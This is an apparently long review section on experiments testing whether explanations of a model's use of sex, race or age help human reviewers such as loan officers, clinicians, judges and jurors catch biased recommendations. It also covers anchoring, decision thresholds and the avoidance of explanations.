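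Even so, the errors became more equal between women and men. Without an explanation, participants mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers but only 22% of the male professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Highlighting gendered words reduced it to about 10 points. The gap in the opposite error, mistaking teachers for professors, also shrank. Highlighting job-related words instead widened both gaps, although the recommendations were the same.

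A simplified example shows how error gaps can shrink without judgment improving. Suppose there are 100 professors and 100 teachers of each sex. The AI calls every woman a teacher and every man a professor. One group of reviewers always follows the AI, and another overrides one recommendation in five, chosen at random.

| | Always follow the AI | Override one in five at random |
|---|---|---|
| Female professors called teachers | 100% | 80% |
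| Male professors called teachers | 0% | 20% |
| Gap | 100 points | 60 points |
| Correct answers overall | 50% | 50% |

Random overrides lead to 20 more female professors and 20 more male teachers being classified correctly, but also to 20 male professors and 20 female teachers being misclassified. This spreads the errors more evenly without changing the total. The effect was similar in the real experiment, although participants didn't override at random. Seeing gendered words made them more likely to reject a stereotyped recommendation, whether or not it was right.

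Participants who saw gendered words also rated the model's procedures less fair, at an average of 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among those who saw job-related words. Those who thought the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. Among participants who saw gendered words, distrust led to more overrides but did not improve their choice of which recommendations to override. Their ratio of helpful to harmful overrides was about the same however fair they thought the model was.

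Sharing errors more evenly can still be worthwhile. If a recruiter uses such a tool to find professors, fewer women miss out because of a stereotype. But a reviewer who overrides in this way does not know which women the model has misjudged, so a loan officer with the same habit would approve more women who would repay and more who would default.

### Why the loan and biography experiments seem to conflict

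Goyal and colleagues found that a visible gender effect made decisions less equal, while Schoeffer and colleagues found that it made errors more equal. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Goyal and colleagues | Schoeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this person repay on time? | Is this person a professor or a teacher? |
| What the explanation showed | A gender bar among bars for loan size, occupation and other features | Mostly or entirely words linked to gender |
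| Whether gender helped predict the answer | Yes, women in the data repaid on time less often | Hardly, since four of the seven women and three of the seven men were professors |
| Undecided answers | Allowed, and counted as agreement with the AI | Not allowed |
| Main measure of fairness | Parity ratio | Gaps in error rates |

The task affected how easily people could do without the AI. A biography contains direct evidence about someone's job, so a reader who distrusts the AI can look for other clues in the text. A loan profile gives much weaker clues about whether someone will repay, so a participant who rejected the model's view of an applicant had little other evidence to use.

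The two experiments also presented their explanations differently. A participant in the loan experiment could ignore the gender bar and still find other reasons to agree with the model. In the biography experiment, the gendered words were the explanation's only support for a recommendation, so rejecting them meant rejecting the whole explanation.

The most important difference is probably whether the attribute looked relevant. The word "she" has no bearing on whether someone is a professor. But a participant who sees that a credit model marked women down may suppose that it found a real pattern in past loans, and in this experiment it had. The rental experiment fits this explanation. Comparable listings in its data averaged about $162 with white hosts and $135 with Black hosts, so agents could bid more accurately, and so earn more, by taking race into account.

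The outcome measure explains less of the conflict than it might seem to. Participants who saw gendered words classified more women as professors, so a parity ratio would probably have improved as well. How undecided answers were counted may matter more. If the gender bar moved some participants from "probably complete" to "neutral" on women whom the model had marked as late, it would have lowered women's recorded acceptance, even though those participants had become less certain rather than more hostile.

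This account is tentative because no experiment has varied these features one at a time. The contrast with the no-explanation condition was also weaker in the biography experiment than in the loan experiment. In the biography experiment, gendered words significantly increased harmful overrides relative to no explanation, but the increase in helpful overrides for women was only marginal. The clearest difference was between gendered and job-related words.

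The loan officer's situation is closer to the loan experiment, because in both the explanation lists sex among credible financial reasons. If the bank removed sex and the model relied on the employment gap instead, the explanation would look even more legitimate. The results for women's colleges and job-related words both suggest that a plausible-looking explanation can make people more willing to accept a biased recommendation.

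Reviewers might do better with a display that states what the model would have recommended without the protected attribute. The bars, colours and highlights in these experiments showed only that the attribute mattered. The bank could tell its officer, "If this applicant were a man: 55%, approve." Dodge and colleagues found this kind of statement the most effective at exposing unfair treatment in a particular case, at least to people who objected to the use of race. The officer would not have to do the calculation that the participant who counted negatives and positives got wrong. Officers might still not approve the loan, though, and they might not look at the explanation at all if they could avoid it.

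### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

A trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 found little sign that professional training helps reviewers spot a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants worked at hospitals in 13 US states, according to AHRQ's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). MDedge reports that 226 of them received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone.

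Each clinician read the case histories, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reported that the predictions were systematically biased in three of those six. Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time.

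Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and explanations did not reduce the harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

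Low bone density is common in old age, which makes it a proxy for age. A clinician who saw the highlight would have had to notice that bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis, realise that it stood in for age, and then discount the prediction. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported that about two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. They were in a similar position to the loan participants who saw a bar for a women's college before being told about proxies.

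The trial is strong evidence that experts can miss bias in an image explanation, but weaker evidence about case-level disclosure, because a highlighted bone is much less explicit than a line reading "Age: raises the chance of pneumonia". Its main outcome was also diagnostic accuracy, not the gap between older and younger patients. Image highlights may be of limited use even without deliberate bias. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such tools, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, but adding highlights raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant improvement.

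### Parole decisions with charts of ethnic bias

Daish and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2026. They asked 48 Americans, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, to decide whether to parole fictional candidates based on real criminal records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The order of the three conditions varied between participants.

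The researchers concluded that the charts made decisions fairer. They measured the gap in each participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between women and men, regardless of its direction. The gaps were smallest when participants had the charts. But most of the significant improvements were relative to decisions made without AI, and the researchers describe the gain over plain recommendations as marginal.

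The participants also had no biased model to correct. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that the AI recommended parole for half of the candidates in every combination of sex, ethnicity and later reoffending. It was therefore right exactly half the time and favoured no group. The researchers paired these recommendations with equal numbers of randomly generated high-bias and low-bias charts, so a chart might indicate a strong bias against Black candidates when the recommendations contained none. The experiment could show how people respond to a warning about bias, but not whether they can find and correct actual bias.

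The gaps would also tend to be smaller in conditions with more decisions, even if participants behaved the same way. When a participant judges four Black and four white candidates, one more mistake about one group than the other produces a gap of 25 percentage points. With 16 candidates in each group, one extra mistake produces a gap of about 6 points.

| | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16 decisions) | With AI and chart (32 decisions) |
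|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average accuracy gap between women and men | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

The last row assumes an unbiased person who judges each candidate correctly 60% of the time, which is close to participants' accuracy in all three conditions. The reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce. The pattern in the table is hard to reconcile with a simulation that Daish and colleagues ran before the study, which found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. The gap between women and men also shrank about as much as the gap between Black and white candidates, although the charts showed only ethnic bias. Chance would produce this, but a general effort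 to be fair could too.

Another reported benefit was a larger share of correct parole refusals, those where the candidate had gone on to reoffend. The average was 45% for people deciding alone, 53% with the AI and 63% with the charts. The 45% is puzzlingly low, because half of the candidates had reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all the refusals they made alone must have been correct. The figure is an average of individual participants' scores, some of which probably rested on very few refusals, so it may exaggerate how much the charts helped.

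Participants agreed with 59% of the AI's recommendations without the charts and 57% with them, which was not a significant difference. They correctly identified the amount of bias in a chart 65% of the time and its direction 60%. A loan officer who misread the direction of the bias could correct the score the wrong way. Participants also rated the system less usable with the charts, at 65 out of 100 compared with 73 without them.

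A better test of such charts would give participants the same number of cases in each condition, with recommendations that actually disadvantaged one group. It would also need to give some participants an accurate chart and others only a general warning, to find out whether people were using the information or just being more careful.

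## Whether naming the attribute primes reviewers, and whether they can set it aside

In Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, people who saw how a model used gender predicted on-time repayment for fewer women, but the experiment did not isolate the reason. A line such as "Sex (woman): −0.5" could affect the bank's loan officer through the word or the number, and the score next to it can have a separate effect.

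*Stereotype activation* means that a cue brings to mind beliefs about a group, which then affect a judgment about one of its members. An officer who reads the word "woman" might start thinking about mothers who leave work, even if nothing suggests this applicant will.

*Statistical justification* means the number gives the officer what looks like a factual reason to treat women differently. An officer with no stereotype about women and debt could learn from the −0.5 that women in the bank's records repaid less often than men with similar finances, and decide that caution is sensible. The Supreme Court worried about this kind of influence in *Buck v. Davis*.

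*Anchoring* is the tendency to start from whatever number is available and adjust too little. It can happen even with absurd numbers. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) cites an experiment in which people gave higher estimates of San Francisco's average temperature if researchers had first asked them whether it was above 558°F.

The model's score of 43% anchors the loan officer's estimate. Suppose the officer would have put the applicant's chance of repayment at 60% without the model, and moves halfway towards any score it shows. The 43% lowers the estimate to about 52%, while the 55% that a man in her position would get lowers it only to about 58%. The sex term therefore lowers the officer's estimate by six points, although the officer may never have thought about her sex.

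| Mechanism | What affects the officer | Would leaving out the sex line prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype activation | The word "woman" | Only partly, if her name or an interview also reveals her sex |
| Statistical justification | The −0.5 beside the word | Mostly, though the officer may guess that women are worse risks |
| Anchoring | The 43% | No |

Officers have no reason to adjust for the sex term unless they know about it. Even if they know and try to adjust, research on anchoring suggests that they will adjust too little. For example, an officer might raise the estimate from 43% to 48% when removing the sex term would raise it to 55%.

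### Racial disparities and support for harsh policies

*Racial Disparities in Incarceration* (Hetey and Eberhardt, 2014) provides the best-known evidence that drawing attention to race can do harm. In 2012, an experimenter at a train station near San Francisco showed white voters a 40-second video of 80 prisoners' mug shots. In one version, 25% of the prisoners were Black, close to the share in California's prisons. In the other version, 45% were Black, close to the share among people imprisoned under the state's "three strikes" law, which imposed 25 years to life for a third felony, even a minor one.

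The voters could then sign a real petition to soften the law. Of those who saw fewer Black prisoners, 52% signed, compared with 27% of those who saw more. Both groups considered the law too harsh to a similar degree, so the video seemed to change their willingness to act rather than their opinion of the law.

With only 62 participants, this result was fragile. The percentages correspond to 15 signatures from 29 people and 9 from 33, which gives a p-value of 0.049. One more signature in the second group would have raised the p-value to about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

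The second experiment gave stronger evidence. Hetey and Eberhardt told 164 white New Yorkers that the state's prison population was either 40% or 60% Black, then asked whether they would have signed a petition to end the police's "stop and frisk" programme. A third of those told 40% said yes, compared with 12% of those told 60%. The people told 60% were also slightly more worried about crime, which accounted for part of the difference.

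Other research has had mixed results. *Structurally unjust*, an article on lay beliefs about racism, cites some studies in which evidence of racial disparities did not change people's policy preferences and others in which it increased support for punitive policies. The article suggests that the problem is presenting evidence of disparities without explaining their causes.

These experiments are closer to bias disclosure than to case-level disclosure, because participants learned about a group and gave an opinion on a policy. A note that the bank's model approves 40% of women and 60% of men could have a similar effect if officers take the gap as evidence about women rather than about the model. But every participant received information about race, and only the size of the disparity varied, so the experiments can't show whether mentioning race is worse than leaving it out. They also can't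 separate stereotype activation from statistical justification, since learning that the prison population is more heavily Black could make people more afraid through either.

### Mock jurors and racially charged trials

Other experiments suggest that drawing attention to race can reduce bias. According to the theory of *aversive racism*, many white Americans believe in equality but hold negative views of Black people that they don't acknowledge. They guard against these views when a situation reminds them of racism, but otherwise act on them.

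Sommers and Ellsworth (2000) tested this in *Race in the Courtroom* by giving people summaries of trials in which the defendant and the victim were of different races. In the first study, 33 white and 29 Black students read about five racially charged cases, such as a locker-room fight involving racial language. The white students rated Black and white defendants about equally guilty. The Black students rated white defendants guiltier than Black defendants (5.7 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale).

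The researchers then gave people from outside the university one of two versions of a domestic assault case. The defendant used racially charged language in one version and made no reference to race in the other. White participants rated a Black defendant as guiltier, more aggressive and more violent than a white defendant only in the version without racial language. Black participants were more lenient towards a Black defendant in both versions.

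The researchers called the difference between the two versions "race salience", although all participants knew the defendant's race in both. In *'Race Salience' in Juror Decision-making* (2009), Sommers and Ellsworth explained that some colleagues had misunderstood the term and planned to test it by telling only some mock jurors the defendant's race. They wrote that they occasionally regretted the term and had found only that white mock jurors were less likely to show racial bias when the incident itself was racially charged.

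Several later experiments supported that narrower finding. Sommers and Ellsworth repeated it with a fight between basketball players, and researchers in England and Wales found the same pattern with a filmed assault. In *Reducing White Juror Bias* (2009), Cohn, Bucolo and colleagues showed white students a video about a Black driver who said he had been fleeing a threatening crowd. The students were less likely to convict him if he said the crowd had shouted racial insults. Their scores on a measure of racist beliefs predicted their verdicts only when he didn't mention race. But the insults may also have made him more sympathetic, and the study had no white defendant for comparison.

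Attempts to raise the subject of race in other ways have been less successful:

- In a 2006 experiment, Sommers asked mock jurors questions about race before the trial, such as how a suspect's race affects treatment by the police. They were then less inclined to think a Black defendant guilty, but the effect had disappeared by the end of the jury's deliberations.
- In a study that Sommers and Ellsworth abandoned and never published, a defence lawyer made sweeping accusations of police racism that the facts hardly supported. The accusations did nothing to reduce white mock jurors' bias.
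- In *Can explicit instructions reduce expressions of implicit bias*, a special instruction about implicit bias had no significant effect on mock jurors' verdicts, confidence or sentences. The researchers also failed to find the usual bias among jurors who received an ordinary instruction, so there may have been nothing for the special one to correct.

Sommers and Ellsworth noted in 2000 that some earlier studies and meta-analyses had also found no racial bias among mock jurors. How much a reminder can reduce bias depends on how biased people would have been without it, which seems to vary a great deal between samples.

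The two bodies of research are compatible if the effect of mentioning a group depends on what the mention makes people think about. Prison statistics can make people think about crime, while racial insults make them think about racism. A loan officer who sees "Sex (woman): −0.5" listed with income and loan size may take it as a fact about credit risk, but one who knows that lenders aren't supposed to penalise women may read it as evidence of discrimination.

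This would also fit the contrast between Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment and Schoeffer and colleagues' biography experiment, but it is pieced together from separate studies, none of which tested it directly.

### Whether people can disregard what they have learned

A bank could show its officers the explanation's line about sex and tell them not to hold it against the applicant. Judges give similar instructions to jurors who have heard inadmissible evidence, and psychologists have studied how well those instructions work.

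The largest review, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006) by Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it supported, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains why the evidence is excluded. When one side objected to evidence and the judge allowed it, jurors seemed to give it more weight because of the dispute.

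Loan officers are more like judges than jurors, since they make similar decisions every day and are trained in the rules. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 American judges at five conferences. Each judge ruled on several invented cases. For each case, some judges also read a fact that the law required them to disregard. Those judges either read a reminder of the rule or had to decide whether the fact was admissible.

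| Fact to disregard | Judges who did not see it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| An injured man's offer to settle for $175,000 | Median award $600,000 | Median award $500,000 |
| An injured man's demand for $10 million | Median award $700,000 | Median award $1 million |
| A plaintiff's private admission to his lawyer that undermined his claim | 56% ruled for him | 29% ruled for him |
| The sexual history of a woman who reported a rape | 49% convicted | 20% convicted |
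| An injured man's old fraud convictions | Median award $500,000 | Median award $400,000 |
| Drug-making that prosecutors had promised not to use | 78 months in prison | 86 months on average |

In the last four rows, the right-hand column includes only judges who had ruled that the fact should not count. The effect of the fraud convictions was marginally significant, and the other effects were significant. For the settlement demands, the averages moved much further than the medians. The $10 million demand raised the average award from $808,000 to $2.2 million. The lower quartile also rose from $325,000 to $575,000 and the upper quartile from $1 million to $3 million, so a few extreme awards did not cause the increase.

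The rape case most closely resembles the loan case because a woman's sexual history can activate a stereotype and also seem relevant to the decision. Judges who excluded this history convicted less than half as often as judges who had never read it. Their conviction rate did not differ significantly from that of the judges who allowed it (1 in 13), but too few judges allowed it for the comparison to show much.

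The judges did manage to ignore a confession that police obtained by violating the defendant's right to a lawyer, and they could judge whether police had good grounds for a search without being swayed by what the search found. So people can sometimes set information aside, but Wistrich and colleagues warned that judges may not be able to tell which information they can reliably ignore. A loan officer who sincerely reports ignoring the explanation's line about sex could likewise be wrong.

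The kind of information also matters. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) ran online experiments in which 1,432 Americans heard an ambiguous theft case, with an arson charge added in some versions. Some participants also learned that the defendant had a criminal record, and others heard evidence from an illegal wiretap. The wiretap evidence made guilty verdicts much more likely. The researchers expected the criminal record to do the same, but it never had a significant effect, even after they varied the experiment several times.

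They then tried four ways of reducing the wiretap's influence. Participants received a plain instruction to ignore it, an instruction that acknowledged how difficult this was, an explanation of why using it would be unfair, or a bonus for reaching the same verdict as most people who had never heard it. These measures reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested a combination of measures on mock jurors in a murder case. The jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence and suggested advice for future jurors. The judge explained why the evidence was unsuitable, and the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for raising it. In their second study, with 624 participants, the odds of convicting were 1.47 times as high among jurors who received only the usual instruction as among those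 who received all the measures. This result only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test.

Their inadmissible evidence was also an old conviction, and it did not significantly affect verdicts even when nobody objected to it. The package may therefore have made jurors more lenient in general, without helping them disregard anything. The same kind of evidence had the least certain effect on Wistrich and colleagues' judges, although older studies found that a criminal record made mock jurors harsher.

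This pattern gives some hope that the loan officer can discount the sex term. People seem to find it easier to discount a criminal record, which suggests what type of person someone is, than a wiretap, which is evidence about the act itself. The sex term is also a generalisation about a type of person, and a weaker one than a criminal record. But a juror usually has testimony about what happened, while the officer has little besides predictions from general characteristics. The −0.5 may therefore carry more weight in a loan decision than an old conviction does in a trial.

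The officer also has an advantage over jurors. The bank can calculate what the score would be without the sex term, but there is no similar way to work out what jurors would have decided if a confession had not been played.

### Decision thresholds and AI recommendations

Telling reviewers to set aside the sex line would not remove the influence of the 43%. Researchers studying this kind of influence need to measure more than accuracy, because a recommendation can change how much evidence people require without changing how often they are right.

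The amount of evidence that someone needs before saying yes is their *decision threshold*. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates the threshold from *sensitivity*, which is how well the person can tell the two kinds of case apart. The formulas are:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of true cases in which the person says yes, and F is the share of false cases in which they do. Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A lower c means the person needs less evidence to say yes.

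Suppose "yes" means "this applicant will default", and a loan officer refuses everyone who gets a yes. The officer sees 200 women and 200 men. In each group, 100 would default and 100 would repay.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of the 100 who would default | 90 | 70 |
| Refused, of the 100 who would repay | 30 | 10 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.81 |
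| Threshold for refusing (c) | −0.38 | +0.38 |

The officer judges 80% of men and 80% of women correctly, and distinguishes good risks from bad ones equally well in both groups. But the officer needs less evidence to refuse a woman, and so wrongly refuses three times as many creditworthy women as men. A study that compared only accuracy between the groups, as Daish and colleagues' parole experiment mainly did, would miss this bias.

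In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) measured how AI help changes thresholds. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Most participants got help, in one of four forms, from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

| Help from the AI | Threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
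| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| A tool for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all groups that received a recommendation needed less evidence than people without AI to say the theme was present. If sensitivity stays the same, a fall of 0.34 in this threshold means that someone who would have wrongly said yes in 10% of cases does so in about 17%. The threshold fell furthest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who had only the exploration tool had roughly the same threshold as people without AI, but took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for those who had only a recommendation.

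Benk and Miller concluded that experts were as susceptible as novices, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task, not professionals. They were better than novices at telling true themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. This suggests that people who are more skilled at a task do not apply a stricter standard of evidence, though the study provides little evidence about experienced loan officers.

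Participants without AI were reluctant to say that a theme was present, while the AI marked themes as present more readily. Part of the shift may also have come from participants sometimes following the AI, which would make their threshold appear lower. Whatever the cause, the errors changed in a way that the accuracy figures did not show.

If recommendations have the same effect in lending, an officer who sees "refuse" will need less evidence to refuse. Because the bank's model recommends refusal more often for women, women would more often face this lower standard for refusal. Hiding the line about sex would not change this. The bank could avoid the problem by correcting the model. It could also avoid it by showing officers the facts for and against a loan without a score or recommendation, but decisions would then take longer and officers would lose whatever accuracy the model adds.

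### An experiment on the line itself

Most of the studies in this section did not involve AI. Jurors heard about convictions and wiretaps, and voters saw prison statistics, but none of them read a list of contributions to a score. Benk and Miller did study AI, but their participants judged word puzzles. Applying any of this work to an explanation such as "Sex (woman): −0.5" requires assuming that people treat a feature attribution like testimony or a statistic.

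Researchers could test the line's effect directly by giving loan officers the same woman's file, with the same 43% and the same recommendation, and changing only that line of the explanation. Every version would show the contributions of income, loan size and employment gap, but omit the base so that nobody could find a missing term by adding up the rest.

| Extra line in the explanation | What it would help to establish |
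|---|---|
| None | How officers treat her when the explanation does not mention sex |
| "Sex (woman): 0.0" | Whether the word alone changes decisions, as stereotype activation would predict |
| "Application channel (online): −0.5" | Whether any additional negative number makes officers harsher |
| "Sex (woman): −0.5" | Whether a penalty for sex has a different effect from the same penalty for something neutral |
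| "Sex (woman): −0.5", with an instruction to disregard it and the reason | Whether officers can set it aside |

Because the score is the same in every version, anchoring would affect them all equally and not distort the comparisons. To measure anchoring separately, the researchers could give one additional group the file without a score and another the file with a score of 55%. They should also test each version both with the applicant's sex visible elsewhere in the file and with it hidden. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether officers were reacting to her sex or to the model's use of it.

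A matching set of files about a man, with "Sex (man): −0.5", would help to separate bias from general severity. If seeing that the model had penalised a person's sex led officers to approve fewer women but more men, the drop for women would more likely come from the officers' beliefs about women than from the extra negative number.

If 50% of officers approved the applicant without the line and 40% approved her with it, the test would need about 385 officers for each version, or 1,925 for the five versions in the table, by the formula used for the auditor's sample. This assumes each officer decides only one file, because officers who decided several might notice what was changing and guess the purpose of the study.

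A single decision can't show what happens after months of use, though. An officer who sees −0.5 in every woman's file might stop noticing it, come to accept it as a fact about women, or conclude that the model is unfair and start adding the 0.5 back. To find out, a bank would have to show the line to some of its officers for several months and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who never saw it.

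## What reviewers' own preferences and incentives do to the information

The case for telling loan officers which protected attributes a model relied on depends on their wanting to treat applicants fairly and lacking only the information to do so. But an officer who thinks women are bad with money may not want to correct a model that marks them down, and might use the explanation selectively. An officer whose bonus depends on repayment may want to correct the model but could lose money by doing so, and might therefore prefer not to read the explanation.

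### Bankers and recruiters with a discriminatory AI

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied people who make such decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The experiment, run in 2023, had three stages:

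1. 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which served as a work test. They also each received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.
2. The researchers trained models to predict which applicants would do best, using age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models used nothing else. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
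3. The professionals said which kinds of applicant they preferred, then chose between two applicants 12 times. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had got more sums right, and bankers kept what their borrower paid back. About a third decided alone, a third had a fair AI and a third had a discriminatory one.

The researchers told participants how their AI worked. Those with the discriminatory AI learned that it used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They saw how heavily it weighted each characteristic. They also saw a grade beside each of an applicant's characteristics, such as two pluses for "Male" and two minuses for "Female". They therefore received model-level disclosure, case-level disclosure and a warning.

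Participants given the discriminatory AI followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Neither AI had much influence. Even when an AI's overall grades put one applicant two steps ahead, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

This weak influence still changed which applicants did well. Professionals deciding alone favoured women over otherwise similar men. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

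German participants tended to prefer German applicants and Italian participants preferred Italians, and people who had stated a preference for one group chose that group more often. These preferences had about the same effect on choices whether participants had a fair AI, a discriminatory one or none, so the AI's bias added to the person's own instead of replacing it. The researchers found no sign that a fair AI helped prejudiced people to discriminate more precisely, which they had worried might happen because such people could take a reliable score and subtract a penalty of their own.

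The experiment shows that disclosure and a warning did not stop a discriminatory AI from influencing professionals. It can't show whether they reduced its influence, because no group used the discriminatory AI without knowing that it discriminated. Such a group might have favoured men even more. The stakes were also low, with average earnings of about €6 for recruiters and €4 for bankers.

In interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers from the experiment said they saw their role as representing their employer, and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. This may be one reason the warning had so little effect. A loan officer who reads "Sex (woman): −0.5" on the bank's screen may also assume it is the bank's policy. The volunteers wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions or the AI's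 had turned out well.

### Loan officers who avoid the explanation

Everyone with an AI in that experiment saw its reasons, but the economist Alex Chan let people choose whether to see them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked online participants to act as loan officers for a private US lender, which would issue real $10,000 loans based on some of their decisions. An AI had rated one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Under the preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), participants could accept the AI's recommendation and approve one loan, or override it and approve both.

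Half of the participants were to receive a bonus regardless of what the borrowers did, and the other half were to receive one that depended on repayment. The sums were $0.50 and $1.00, according to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. Participants with a stake in repayment were more eager to see the scores but more inclined to avoid the explanations, especially if they had heard that the explanations could involve race and gender. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

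In one variant, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The difference between the two pay groups almost vanished, so reviewers were not avoiding the explanations simply to save reading. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance. Someone who has not seen that the AI penalised a borrower for her race can make the profitable choice without feeling responsible for discrimination.

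Other people did not accept that excuse. Chan let participants pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had gone along with a biased recommendation. Altiorem reports that the penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the score.

Participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it had penalised non-white or female borrowers. Altiorem gives the increase as 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%. This implies that overrides rose from about 18% to 26%, so roughly three-quarters still followed the AI's recommendation.

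This modest effect is in the opposite direction from the one in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, where people who saw a bar for gender predicted on-time repayment for fewer women. The tasks may explain the difference. Chan's participants decided whether a person would get money, and they could approve the second borrower without taking anything from the first. They seem to have made the extra overrides because they objected to acting on the bias, since Altiorem reports that changes in their beliefs about accuracy did not account for those overrides.

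Chan's second experiment removed the conflict with fairness and measured how much people would pay for an explanation that could help them predict better. Participants considered a past borrower whom an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They named the most they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a full-time professional certificate.

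This news should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants needed it to know whether the gap had led to the label, in which case they could now disregard the label, or something else had, in which case the label was still valid. But the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

The loan applicant's employment gap also contributed −0.5 to her score. An officer who knows she spent the time gaining a qualification could set that term aside and get a total of +0.2, a 55% chance of repayment, before considering the sex term. An officer who sees only "43%, refuse" doesn't know how much the gap counted. The officers who know the most about an applicant therefore have the most to gain from an explanation, but Chan's result suggests they may also be the most likely to think they don't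 need one.

### How leaving sex out of a prediction can preserve a bias

Some reviewers want to be accurate but start from a mistaken belief about a group. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) formally models such a reviewer. The model concerns whether the prediction should take account of group membership, but it also has consequences for what to tell the reviewer.

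Suppose the bank rates past borrowers from 0 to 100 for reliability, and the officer has to estimate the rating a new applicant will earn. Consider only women and men with identical finances.

1. In truth, the men average 72 and the women 70, a gap of 2 points.
2. The officer believes that the men average 70 and the women 60, a gap of 10 points. The officer is not certain, and the belief about each average has a standard deviation of τ = 10.
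3. The bank has records for 36 women and 36 men. Individual ratings vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of σ = 20.
4. The bank shows the officer either the average for all 72 people or the average for the applicant's own sex.
5. The officer combines the prior belief with the figure on the screen, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

If m is the number of records for each sex, the weight on the bank's figure is:

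w = mτ² / (σ² + mτ²) = (36 × 100) / (400 + 36 × 100) = 0.9

The officer who sees separate averages ends up with a gap of (1 − w) × 10 + w × 2, which is 2.8 points. The officer who sees the joint average learns that borrowers in general are more reliable than expected, but nothing about the difference between women and men, so the gap stays at 10 points. The table assumes that the averages in the bank's records match the true ones.

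| What determines the estimate | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer alone | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| The officer, shown the joint average of 71 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 10 |
| The officer, shown the average for the applicant's sex | 69 | 71.8 | 2.8 |
| The joint average, with no officer | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| The average for the applicant's sex, with no officer | 70 | 72 | 2 |

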